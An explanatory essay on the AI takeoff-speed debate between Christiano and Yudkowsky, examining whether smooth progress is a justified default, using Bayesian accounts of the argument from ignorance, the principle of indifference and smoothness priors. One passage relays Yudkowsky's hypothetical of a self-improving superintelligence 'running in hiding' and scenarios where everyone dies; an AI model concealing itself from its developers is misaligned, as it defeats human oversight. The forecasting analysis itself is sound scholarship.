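# Smoothness as a default in AI takeoff forecasting, and the charge that it argues from ignorance

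## The takeoff dispute and the charge of arguing from ignorance

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, together with the effects on the world. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how fast it will be and how much warning it will give. A hard takeoff is a rise to far superhuman ability within days to months, without large economic effects beforehand. *AI takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, extends the range down to minutes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

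Whether takeoff is slow or hard affects what people should be doing now. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a slow takeoff would leave time to test systems a little below human level and to bring governments on board. A hard takeoff would leave almost no time and no chance of trial and error, so people would need a theory of how to make AI safe beforehand.

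Nobody has observed a takeoff or fully explained how intelligence works, so much of the dispute is about what to expect from a hidden mechanism. An unfamiliar shower poses the same problem on a small scale. The bather can see the dial and feel the water but cannot see the valve. The valve is a black box, a process whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are unknown. Before touching the dial, the bather might put the chance that a small turn will scald at one in fifty. That number is a prior, the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question. A bather who turns the dial slightly and expects slightly warmer water is relying on a default, a conclusion that a reasoner keeps unless given sufficient reason to abandon it.

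It is usually sensible to assume that a small turn of a shower tap will change the water temperature only slightly. That assumption might rest on a hundred earlier showers, on knowledge of how mixing valves work, or only on a feeling that small causes have small effects. These are not equally good reasons to rely on it when a mistake could cause a burn.

### From the 2008 debate to the essays of 2018

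The dispute took its familiar shape in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They argued about whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". According to Alexander, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with inventions accumulating over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

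Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good at improving one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The next day he gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team first publicly demonstrated the computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart built these tools partly to help build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders, and he asked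 why a small team of AI minds should fare any differently.

Yudkowsky answered with a mechanism he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought it partly explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The later dispute was therefore already present in 2008. Hanson wanted a reason to depart from the historical pattern, and Yudkowsky thought that he had one and that the pattern was irrelevant.

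Ten years later, the argument had changed few minds. Katja Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, called it disappointing for that reason and complained that much of the evidence seemed to be in personal conversations. She had started a written collection of the reasons to expect a jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published it on 23 February 2018 as *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Grace wrote that Christiano had had "basically the same idea at the same time", and his essay "Takeoff speeds" is dated 24 February.

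AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as a single advance that lifts some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. In one record of computer chess, for instance, the review finds a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years. AI Impacts first considers how likely a large discontinuity would be "with no particular knowledge of AGI as a technology", and concludes that the chance is quite low because such jumps have been rare in technology generally. It then considers arguments that AGI is special. It finds none of them convincing, though it calls the question open, and Grace added that she was "probably missing things", since many people who had thought about it disagreed with her.

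This default is very explicit. The reviewers set aside whatever anyone might know about AI's inner workings, start from technology in general, and depart from that starting point only if given a reason. They do, however, use a record of past cases in place of the missing knowledge.

### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano argues that before there is an incredibly powerful AI there will be one that is merely very powerful, and that this lesser system will already have changed the world a great deal. His grounds are mostly the history of technology and the pressure on competing developers to build whatever is useful. To make the claim checkable, he predicts that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling,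 and so on.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, by Alexander's figure, or grows just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If output is 100 today, a slow takeoff under this test might raise it to 119, 141, 168 and 200 over four years, and only afterwards from 200 to 400 in a single year. In a hard takeoff, output would rise from 100 to 103 to 106, then change too abruptly for annual percentages to be a useful measure.

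On the natural reading of "complete," the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, any economy that had not shrunk just before its one-year doubling would pass the test. Output that doubled during 2050, for example, would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. He found a possible case around the beginning of agriculture, in about 9000 BC, though the records for that time are sparse.

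The test measures economic output, which only indirectly reflects what AI systems can do. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up so little of the economy that it has no major effect on growth until it is nearly transformative. Christiano's condition would fail in that world, even though the technology never jumped.

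Yudkowsky accepted the test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a year in which output doubled. Given that, he said, it was "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first. He objected to the essay's picture of its opponents, whom Christiano had described as expecting growth to go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky himself mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody died, within seconds, with no 3,000% phase.

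### The exchange of September 2021

These last remarks and the charge of arguing from ignorance come from the same chat log. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, had asked Yudkowsky to respond to "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky did so live on 14 September 2021, passage by passage, and then talked with Christiano. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), came out that November and has become a standard reference. *Foom and Doom 1*, a later post on the same dispute, cites it for what the post's author considers a classic Christiano-style rebuttal, that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it.

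Later in his commentary, Yudkowsky reached the essay's discussion of chimpanzees and humans, a case Christiano admits is awkward for him. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet humans build nuclear plants and chimpanzees do not, so a modest change in the brain seems to have enormously increased what it could do. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. A process can smoothly improve what it optimises while everything else changes abruptly. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness, so usefulness should grow far more steadily. He thought this explained the leap more simply than the idea that intelligence is very unlike other technologies. He added that the more plausible someone finds this explanation beforehand, the less they can learn from the leap about the nature of intelligence.

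Yudkowsky was not persuaded. "There's an argument from ignorance at the core of all this," he wrote, meaning an argument that infers a claim from the lack of evidence or argument against it. As he heard the reasoning, the leap happened while evolution was doing one thing and AI developers will be doing another, so perhaps matters will go differently this time, and perhaps the path from AI technology to economic impact will resemble the industries where investment and performance make a smooth graph. In his telling, the reasons for expecting this were that "smooth things are default", the awkward precedent no longer applies, and "who knows what's inside that black box".

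He agreed that evolution and AI development differ. He objected that the essay finds a reason to discount the precedent and then returns to its original view, as though smoothness needed no argument of its own. A smooth path from technology to impact is itself a particular curve, he said, and not the one seen in the human case. He wanted Christiano to say which curves relating investment to results had produced the human leap, and how the same curves, rearranged for people building AI, would produce a gradual climb. He wondered whether this was an "unfair demand for rigor", and answered that he had tried to argue in that way in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 technical report.

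The line about the black box is Yudkowsky's parody, and the passage he was answering contains no such sentence. That passage claims that features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time, and it draws an inference from what AI developers will be aiming at. These arguments could be wrong, but they are not appeals to ignorance. The charge must therefore be that they are too weak to support the conclusion, which really rests on an unargued preference for smooth curves.

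Yudkowsky then wrote, "But we do know more than this." The human case, he argued, shows that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can yield something that generalises far more widely, so we have at least some knowledge of the mechanism. This complaint is independent of the first. Someone might agree that ignorance gives no support to smoothness and still think that human evolution is weak evidence about AI. Alexander came close to the latter view after Christiano convinced him not to put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison. He also noticed that Yudkowsky kept returning to this analogy, despite wanting to reason about the mechanism instead of using analogies.

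### What neither man was claiming

The labels make the two positions sound further apart than they are. Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. He expects AI that improves AI to bring "runaway growth", and the most powerful systems to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" because of weaker ones. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post that weighs his arguments, notes that his continuous takeoff is still much faster than in any mainstream view. He also doesn't treat his default as certain. Alexander reports, with some surprise, that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

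Yudkowsky thinks that powerful inventions have precursors. He said that a nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before the first one became critical, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes, though "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". He was willing to guarantee that, however abrupt the takeoff, someone would be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it, perhaps including GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of 2020). He even expects the world economy to stay on its trend right up to the end, because he thinks world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance.

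Yudkowsky denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He sketched a story in which an AI company has a system improve its own design, adds computing power, and ends up with a superintelligence running in hiding. He insisted that this was one possibility among others and that his view did not depend on it. As a counterexample, the story shows that a model can have smooth precursors and an abrupt outcome without contradiction, but it does not show how likely an abrupt outcome is. Yudkowsky clearly thought the gradual path unlikely, and described it as "a specific miracle".

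Christiano starts from gradual change and asks what would make AI an exception, while Yudkowsky starts from the expectation that a gradual path would need special luck and asks where that luck would come from. Neither has a complete account of the process behind AI progress, and their exchange leaves open what could justify a default in either direction.

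## When absence of evidence supports a conclusion

In 1690, John Locke gave the name "argument from ignorance" to a move in debate in which one person offers a proof and requires the other to accept it or offer a better one. ICAR's *Argument From Ignorance*, an entry in a French research laboratory's dictionary of argumentation, quotes his reply that he saw no reason to go another man's way merely "because I know not a better".

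Logic textbooks now use the name more broadly, and their usual example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." Few people find this convincing, but doctors seem to reason the same way when they prescribe a drug because trials found no side effects. Whether Yudkowsky's charge weakens the case for smoothness depends on how these two arguments differ.

### Searches, records and burdens

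Someone who looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and finds none has a reason to think that no bear has come by. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses this case to argue that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever people have actually searched for something that is more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A person who never goes outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Background knowledge matters too. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely whether or not a bear came, so it isn't evidence.

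Sometimes the inference rests on a complete record instead of a search. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, borrow an example from the philosopher Douglas Walton. A traveller wants to know whether the 13:00 from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield, sees that the timetable doesn't list Hatfield, and concludes that it doesn't stop there. The conclusion is safe because timetables list every stop, a property that philosophers call epistemic closure. Closure comes in degrees. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but it means he is coming if everyone has answered.

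Locke's case involves neither a search nor a record. In an example from Lander University's teaching page *Argumentum ad Ignorantiam*, one speaker says it is impractical to send astronauts to Mars and another disagrees. Asked for reasons, the second speaker replies, "try to prove me wrong". He has learned nothing about Mars and has only shifted the burden of proof to the first speaker.

Courts have good reason to place the burden of proof on one side. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) point out in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* that a trial has to end in a practical decision, whereas people in a discussion often want only to become more or less confident of something. They can do that without a threshold such as reasonable doubt. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies to them and defends a burden of proof for ordinary conversation that resembles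 the legal one in some respects.

For takeoff, deciding what to do is different from deciding what to believe. A government could reasonably put the burden of proof on whoever says that preparing for a hard takeoff is unnecessary, because being unprepared for one would do so much harm. That is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and neither it nor a rule that favoured smoothness would change how probable either kind of takeoff is.

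### When a clean result means something

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn have an account that covers both the drug and the ghosts. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are simply weak inductive arguments, with nothing wrong in their form. Their tool is Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a degree of belief when evidence comes in. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, apply it to a toxicity test. With "clean" for a test that finds no harm, the rule reads:

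P(safe | clean) = P(clean | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(clean | safe) × P(safe) + P(clean | harmful) × P(harmful)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that the drug is safe given a clean result. This probability depends only on the prior probability that the drug is safe, the chance that a safe drug tests clean, and the test's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful drugs it catches.

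If half of 200 drugs are harmful, the prior probability that a drug is safe is 0.5. A safe drug has a 0.9 chance of a clean result, so 90 of the 100 safe drugs test clean. If the test catches 90% of harmful drugs, 10 of those also test clean. Of the 100 clean results, 90 belong to safe drugs, so a clean result raises the probability that a drug is safe from 0.5 to 0.9.

If the test instead catches only 10% of harms, the same 90 safe drugs test clean, but so do 90 harmful ones, and the probability stays at 0.5. Even fifty clean results would leave it unchanged, because each is as likely from a harmful drug as from a safe one. Finding no evidence of harm supports the conclusion that a drug is safe only if a harmful drug would probably have produced such evidence.

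How far a clean result should persuade someone also depends on their prior. Someone who had given "safe" a prior of only 0.1 would move to 0.5 after a clean result from the 90% test, and would remain undecided on evidence that nearly convinced somebody else. Hahn and Oaksford explain the ghost argument in the same terms. People think that ghosts are unlikely to begin with, and they doubt that any available test could detect one. These two estimates put the argument at the very bottom of the scale, though an argument of the same form can rank near the top when the estimates are different.

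The account also explains why a positive finding usually convinces people more than a negative one. Suppose a test detects half of all harmful drugs and gives a false alarm for one safe drug in ten. If a drug has a 0.5 probability of being harmful before the test, a positive result raises that probability to 0.83, while a negative result raises the probability that it is safe only to 0.64. Hahn and colleagues report that many clinical and psychological tests are also better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting every case.

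Looking for unusual economic growth before a takeoff is a test of the 10% kind, because ordinary growth does almost nothing to distinguish a coming hard takeoff from a slow one. Yudkowsky expects growth to look ordinary until the end, and it would also look ordinary if a slow takeoff were still some years off. So the fact that nobody has seen the start of a hard takeoff is very weak evidence that one is unlikely.

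People's judgements follow the theory at least roughly. In Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 experiment, participants read short dialogues and were more convinced by fifty tests that found no effect than by one. Hahn and colleagues then asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate arguments about subjects such as privatised transport and cloning on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. The difference between positive and negative arguments was much smaller, with averages of 4.53 and 4.27, and the character's prior belief had an even smaller effect.

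In another experiment, participants rated arguments that follow the ghost argument's pattern, from "nobody says it isn't so" to "it is so". They generally rated them low, with an average of 3.36, but one did well. Participants were fairly willing to conclude that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent (6.16). They were less willing to conclude that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0). So the pattern does not by itself make an argument weak.

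Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested how people interpret missing information. Participants read a university application from James, who wanted to study mathematics, and a reference that mentioned only his punctuality and smart appearance. When the referee was his maths teacher, their opinion of James fell. When the referee was a tutor who saw him once a term, it did not reliably change, presumably because such a tutor would have had little to report about his mathematics anyway. These experiments show that people are sensitive to the factors in the formula, but not that the formula is the correct standard. The case for that comes from probability theory. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend the approach to other supposed fallacies, including begging the question, and again make an argument's strength depend on its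 content.

### The charge, premise by premise

Yudkowsky accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance in a single angry paragraph. Laid out in steps, the reasoning that he attributed to Christiano is roughly this:

1. The one known leap in general intelligence, from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans, had special causes, because evolution was not selecting for usefulness.
2. AI developers will be selecting for usefulness, so the leap doesn't transfer to AI.
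3. Nobody knows the mechanism that will connect AI technology to its effects on the world.
4. When the mechanism is unknown, smooth change is the default.
5. So people should expect AI's effects to grow smoothly.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky disputes premises 2 and 3. But if he conceded both, premises 1 to 3 would remove a reason to expect a jump, and the rest of the argument would depend on premise 4. If "abrupt" replaced "smooth" in premise 4, the same three premises would lead just as well to a hard takeoff.

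Refuting an argument for a hard takeoff should only undo that argument's effect, which is easy to miss because refuting an opponent feels like progress. Suppose Alice gives a hard takeoff a 30% chance, hears the argument from human evolution, and goes up to 60%. Christiano then convinces her that the argument has no force. She should go back to 30%. She would need a further reason to go down to 10%, because she has learned only that one argument for a jump was bad. Bob starts at 70%, rises to 90% on hearing the argument, and finds Christiano's reply equally convincing. He should go back to 70%, so he will still expect a hard takeoff. Alice and Bob now agree about evolution and Christiano's reply, but they still disagree about takeoff because they started with different probabilities.

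Stephens mentions a textbook diagnosis by the logicians Woods, Irvine and Walton that closely fits this mistake. They say the fallacy comes from confusing a refutation that shows a claim is false with one that shows only that an argument for it is faulty. A reply to the chimpanzee argument shows at most that the argument is faulty.

One failed argument for a jump may be no evidence against it, but a long search that finds only failed arguments can be. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that under fairly mild conditions, finding no good argument for a claim lowers its probability. The person must be unsure how many good arguments for the claim exist. The more there are, the more probable the claim must be and the more likely the person must be to have found one. The failure to find one must also bear on the claim only through what it indicates about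 how many there are.

In 2018, AI Impacts published a survey of the arguments for a sudden jump and found none of them convincing. That result is some evidence against a jump. Its strength depends on how likely the survey was to find a good argument if one existed. Grace's own doubts about the survey's completeness suggest that this likelihood was only moderate.

Eva and Hartmann also raise the objection that the same reasoning works against the opposite claim. Someone who notices the lack of good arguments for a jump but overlooks the lack of good arguments for smoothness is guilty of what they call "selective epistemic vision". They allow exceptions where a person has views about possible arguments on only one side, but takeoff is not such a case, because people have been offering arguments in both directions since 2008. A fair search has to cover both.

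The inference to premise 5 is therefore justified only if premise 4 has independent support. That support might come from a formal reason to give smooth curves a higher prior, or from the history of technology, where Christiano mostly looks for it. He writes that abrupt gains from a single missing ingredient don't "seem common historically", and he asks people who expect a fast takeoff for their best examples. This is an argument from a failed search, which is reasonable when the search is good. Yudkowsky answered with a list that included fission weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Whether those are good examples is a historical question that the charge of arguing from ignorance doesn't help to answer.

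### The mirror-universe essay

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano considers whether many weak arguments for a fast takeoff might add up to a strong one. He replies that each factor is "perfectly consistent with the continuous change story", so none of them undermines it at all. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because evidence consistent with two hypotheses still favors one if it is more likely under that one. A clean test result is consistent with a harmful drug, since even the good test passes ten harmful drugs in a hundred, but the result still cuts the probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.1.

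Small differences in likelihood also add up. Someone who gives a hard takeoff a 20% chance might find five independent considerations, each 1.5 times as likely if takeoff will be hard as if it will be slow. None would justify much of a change alone, but together they raise the probability to about 65%. Christiano can avoid this result if every consideration is exactly as likely either way, which may be what he meant. He would then have to show this for each consideration, and showing that it is consistent with a slow takeoff wouldn't be enough.

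Yudkowsky replied by asking about a "mirror-universe essay" that treats fast takeoff as the default and "painstakingly shows" how particular arguments for slow takeoff might fail. He didn't write that essay, but his other comments in Yudkowsky and Christiano supply most of the material. Weaker systems will come before the strongest one, but perhaps nobody will find much use for them. Competitors will invest heavily in AI, but perhaps not in the research that turns out to matter, just as most spending on travelling machines did not go to the Wright brothers. Useful products will appear, but regulators may keep them off the market for years. All of this is possible, and the mirror essay could then conclude that the case for slow takeoff has failed and that everyone should go back to expecting a hard takeoff.

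If the mirror essay is unconvincing, the pattern it shares with the original cannot be what makes the original convincing. Anyone who accepts Christiano's conclusion must be relying on something the mirror essay lacks, and should be able to say what it is. This seems a fair and useful demand, since people who share a default seldom notice they are using it.

But the test doesn't show that the two defaults are equally good. Suppose bears had visited the cabin on three of the last hundred nights. Someone could write an essay that presumes a visit tonight and finds a possible flaw in every reason to doubt it, but the chance of a visit would still be about 3%. If gradual change is anywhere near as common in technology as nights without bears are at the cabin, Christiano has a base rate to support his default, which the mirror author lacks. The test also doesn't address his positive claim that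 performance tends to improve steadily when people are working to improve it. A mirror author would need an equally plausible claim on the other side.

The same test applies to Yudkowsky's own reasoning. He invents a defender of slow takeoff called Simplicio and asks him to describe an AI that could double the world economy in four years without being able to end the world. Simplicio has no answer, and Yudkowsky complains that "this whole field of argument" offers no concrete examples. He is treating the missing story as a reason to doubt that this could happen. This is an argument from a failed search, and the search was weak, because Yudkowsky promptly thought of a story himself, in which a persuasive language model on Twitter wins voters over to open borders and new housing, which doubles world output. He thought that everyone would still die afterwards, but the four-year doubling would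 have come first. Later that evening Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors among the places where AI could raise output. Yudkowsky did say something to the effect that regulators would get in the way, but that claim needs its own evidence.

The next day he stated his objection more moderately. He was willing to discuss a world in which many firms invest in every promising path and progress comes from many small improvements. He conceded that such conditions have precedents in "particular industries with high competition and steady benchmark progress". But he objected to having that world "thrust upon us as a default".

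## Whether ignorance alone favours smooth curves

People who plot a few measurements usually join them with a smooth curve. In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1905) asks what justifies this. When he draws such a curve, he avoids sharp angles and sudden changes of curvature, and he lets it pass near the points instead of through them because every measurement contains some error. With better instruments, he would keep the curve closer to the points. He prefers smooth curves because, before seeing any data, he thinks a law is more probable if its curve is continuous, or if its slope and curvature change only a little.

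This is a smoothness prior, one that gives more probability to curves without jumps or sharp bends. Poincaré argues that without it nobody could infer a law from a finite number of observations, and "science would cease to exist". He does not derive it from ignorance, and he admits that a strict proof would be difficult. In the same chapter, which Del Vecchio Junior (2016) traces to an 1899 article, Poincaré recalls that physicists had once also thought simple laws more probable than complicated ones. They had since given up that belief, at least officially, but kept their belief in continuity.

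His argument shows that scientists need some such assumption, but not that it is true of any particular process. It also falls well short of supporting a slow takeoff, because a continuous curve can be arbitrarily steep. World output could grow a thousandfold in an afternoon and still pass through every value on the way. Ruling that out requires a claim about how quickly output can change, which continuity alone doesn't provide.

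David Hume raised a more general difficulty in the eighteenth century, which is that neither logic nor experience can show that the future will resemble the past. We can imagine nature changing without contradiction, and any argument from experience already assumes that new cases will resemble old ones. The past success of smooth extrapolation therefore doesn't show that it will keep working. But this problem affects every forecast, including Yudkowsky's inference from human evolution, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of takeoff to the other.

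Nelson Goodman raised another problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things that people examine before some date and find green, and to all other things if they are blue. If the date is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same record therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the second implies that emeralds dug up next year will be blue.

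Growth forecasts can disagree in the same way. A forecast of 3% annual growth for ever fits all the data so far, and so does a forecast of 3% until 2035 and 3,000% a year afterwards. The steady curve is a straight line on ordinary logarithmic paper, while the other would be straight on paper whose scale changes in 2035. Nobody uses such paper, and Goodman thought this kind of fact mattered because we should prefer terms that people have often used in past predictions. If he was right, the preference for the steady curve comes from a history of use, which a reasoner who knew nothing would not have.

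### Equal chances for unknown cases

Under the principle of indifference, the usual way to turn ignorance into numbers, someone who has no reason to favour one outcome over another should give them equal probabilities. This works well for dice, but as the philosopher John Norton explains in *Problems for Probability*, people make dice perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. The equal probabilities therefore come from knowing how dice are made and rolled, not from ignorance.

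When people know less, the principle of indifference can give contradictory probabilities. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) repeats John Maynard Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, though nobody knows which. Assigning equal chances to all three gives France a probability of one third. But Ireland and Great Britain make up the British Isles, and assigning equal chances to France and the British Isles gives France a probability of one half.

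The best-known case is a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If someone draws a chord across a circle at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, sets out three answers. The chord is long enough exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre, so the answer is 1/2 if the midpoint is equally likely to be at any distance from the centre. If the midpoint is equally likely to fall in any equal patch of area, the answer is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area. If one end of the chord is fixed and the other is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circumference, the answer is 1/3, because the other end must land on the opposite third of the circle.

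Shackel argues in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are only two ways to resolve the paradox, which are to show that Bertrand ran several questions together or to show that his question has a single answer. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to show that it has a single answer. He thought that people should be indifferent between problems rather than between events. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, so if his problem has a definite answer, shrinking or shifting the circle slightly must not change that answer. Jaynes proved that 1/2 is the only one of the three answers that meets this condition. He and a colleague then stood over a five-inch circle and tossed broom straws at it, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

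Jaynes's straw-tossing experiment is impressive, but he admitted that a precise machine could toss straws to produce any pattern. Drory (2015) notes that even Jaynes's critics tend to agree that his symmetries lead to one solution, but he disagrees. According to R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015), Drory suggests impaling the straws on darts and throwing the darts, and he concludes that Jaynes's principle "does not make the problem well-posed". If he is right, the answer of 1/2 depends partly on how people toss straws, a fact about the world that they can check by tossing more. Forecasters can't make the same kind of check on AI takeoff, because they can't run it 128 times.

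The principle of indifference still has defenders. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, appeals to the intuition that a person should become less confident of any particular outcome as the list of possible outcomes grows. This is plausible once someone has decided what counts as a separate outcome, but for takeoff that decision matters a great deal.

### Four ways to be ignorant about the length of a takeoff

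Suppose someone knows only that takeoff will last no more than ten years. If they treat every duration up to ten years as equally likely, they give a takeoff of under one year a probability of 10%.

Someone else might spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the duration, so that one to ten days seems as likely as ten to a hundred days. With a range from one day to ten years, the chance of a takeoff of under a year is then log(365) ÷ log(3,650), or about 72%. A third person might spread probability evenly over speed, defined as one divided by duration, and would be almost certain that takeoff will take less than a year.

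| What gets equal chances | Range of durations | Under 1 year | Under 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0 to 10 years | 10% | 2.5% |
| Logarithm of duration | 1 day to 10 years | 72% | 55% |
| Logarithm of duration | 1 minute to 10 years | 85% | 76% |
| Speed | 1 day to 10 years | 99.8% | 99% |

Every answer in this table assumes the same ignorance about AI. The three-month column is closer to what people mean by a hard takeoff, and its answers range from 2.5% to 99%. Someone defending an abrupt default could choose the logarithm of duration and look as modest as someone who chose duration itself to defend a gradual one.

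The logarithm has a better claim than the others, because it treats duration and speed alike. Norton discusses the same feature in an old puzzle about a glass of wine and water, in which the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If every value of that ratio is equally likely, the probability that the glass holds more water than wine is two thirds. If every value of the ratio of wine to water is equally likely, the probability that it holds more wine is two thirds. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of either ratio makes both probabilities one half, though Norton points out that other distributions respect the symmetry too.

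Jaynes argued separately for the logarithmic rule when the unknown quantity is a length of time. He thought that two ignorant people, one measuring in minutes and the other in seconds, are in the same state of knowledge and so should use the same distribution. Norton replies that both know a minute has sixty seconds, so they can tell that one of them will get the larger number, and their situations are not quite the same. For takeoff, the rule also needs upper and lower limits, since without them the probabilities cannot add up to one. Changing the shortest possible takeoff from a day to a minute raises the chance of a takeoff in under a year from 72% to 85%, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer either limit.

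Norton thinks the mistake is to represent ignorance with a probability at all. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every statement that could be true or false. They believe "takeoff will last under a year" exactly as much as "takeoff will last under a year or over five years". Probabilities cannot work like this, because adding a separate possibility with a nonzero probability raises the total.

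This seems right as a description of complete ignorance, but a forecaster could not use such a state. Norton acknowledges that it resists updating by Bayes' theorem, so a person in that state could not learn from evidence in the usual way. Some forecasters would rather use a range of probabilities than give up probabilities altogether. In any case, anyone who does learn from evidence about takeoff must have started with some opinion, however weak, about how that evidence bears on takeoff.

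In some problems, the choice of a starting opinion hardly matters. Poincaré's example is a roulette wheel with narrow, alternating red and black compartments. Nobody knows how hard the croupier will spin it, but as long as the probability of each final angle changes little from one compartment to the next, the way the wheel is built makes the chance of red about one half. Poincaré concluded that the theory of probability is useful for problems whose answer stays the same whatever continuous distribution one starts from. The table shows that the answer for the length of a takeoff does depend on the starting distribution.

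### Priors over whole curves

Duration is a single number, whereas a smoothness prior has to cover an entire curve. Poincaré worked on this too. Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, describe how in 1896 he wrote an unknown function as an endless sum:

f(x) = A₀ + A₁x + A₂x² + …

Poincaré gave each coefficient in the power series of an unknown function f a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, then asked for the probable value of f at a new point, given its values at some others. Oates and Sullivan point out that when there are infinitely many coefficients, no distribution can make every value of every coefficient equally likely, as an ignorant person might prefer. Someone therefore has to choose how widely each coefficient can vary, and that choice affects how much the curve wiggles.

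A prior over curves can guarantee continuity and still rule out smoothness. Of the many ready-made priors statisticians have, Brownian motion is a simple example. Over any interval, the value changes by a random amount that is independent of all earlier changes and typically larger for longer intervals. The path never jumps, but it is so jagged that it has no definite slope anywhere.

Even so, someone with this prior who sees a few exact values will join them with straight lines as a best guess. Oates and Sullivan recount how Albert Sul'din, a Soviet mathematician, used the prior around 1959 to justify the trapezoidal rule, which estimates the area under a curve by joining points with straight lines. Mike Larkin, working in Britain and Canada, used it to attach a margin of error to the area. The variance of the area is one twelfth of the sum of the cubes of the gaps between points, so a gap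 twice as wide contributes eight times as much.

A smoother prior applies Brownian motion to the slope of the curve instead of its height. Adding up the slopes over time gives integrated Brownian motion, whose paths have a slope at every point. Under this prior, the best guess from noisy data is a smoothing spline, a chain of cubic curves that join without corners.

Both belong to a wider family, Gaussian processes, in which the modeller chooses how closely the values at two times are related. One common choice makes the correlation exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the time between them and ℓ is a length scale. For values a year apart, the correlation is 0.995 if ℓ is ten years, 0.61 if ℓ is one year and 0.0003 if ℓ is three months. All of these settings produce perfectly smooth curves, but a curve with the shortest scale can reverse direction several times in a year. No known value of ℓ follows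 from ignorance alone, and *Resolution and Scale Independent Function Matching* (2010) mentions several competing proposals for setting the similar scale in spline fitting.

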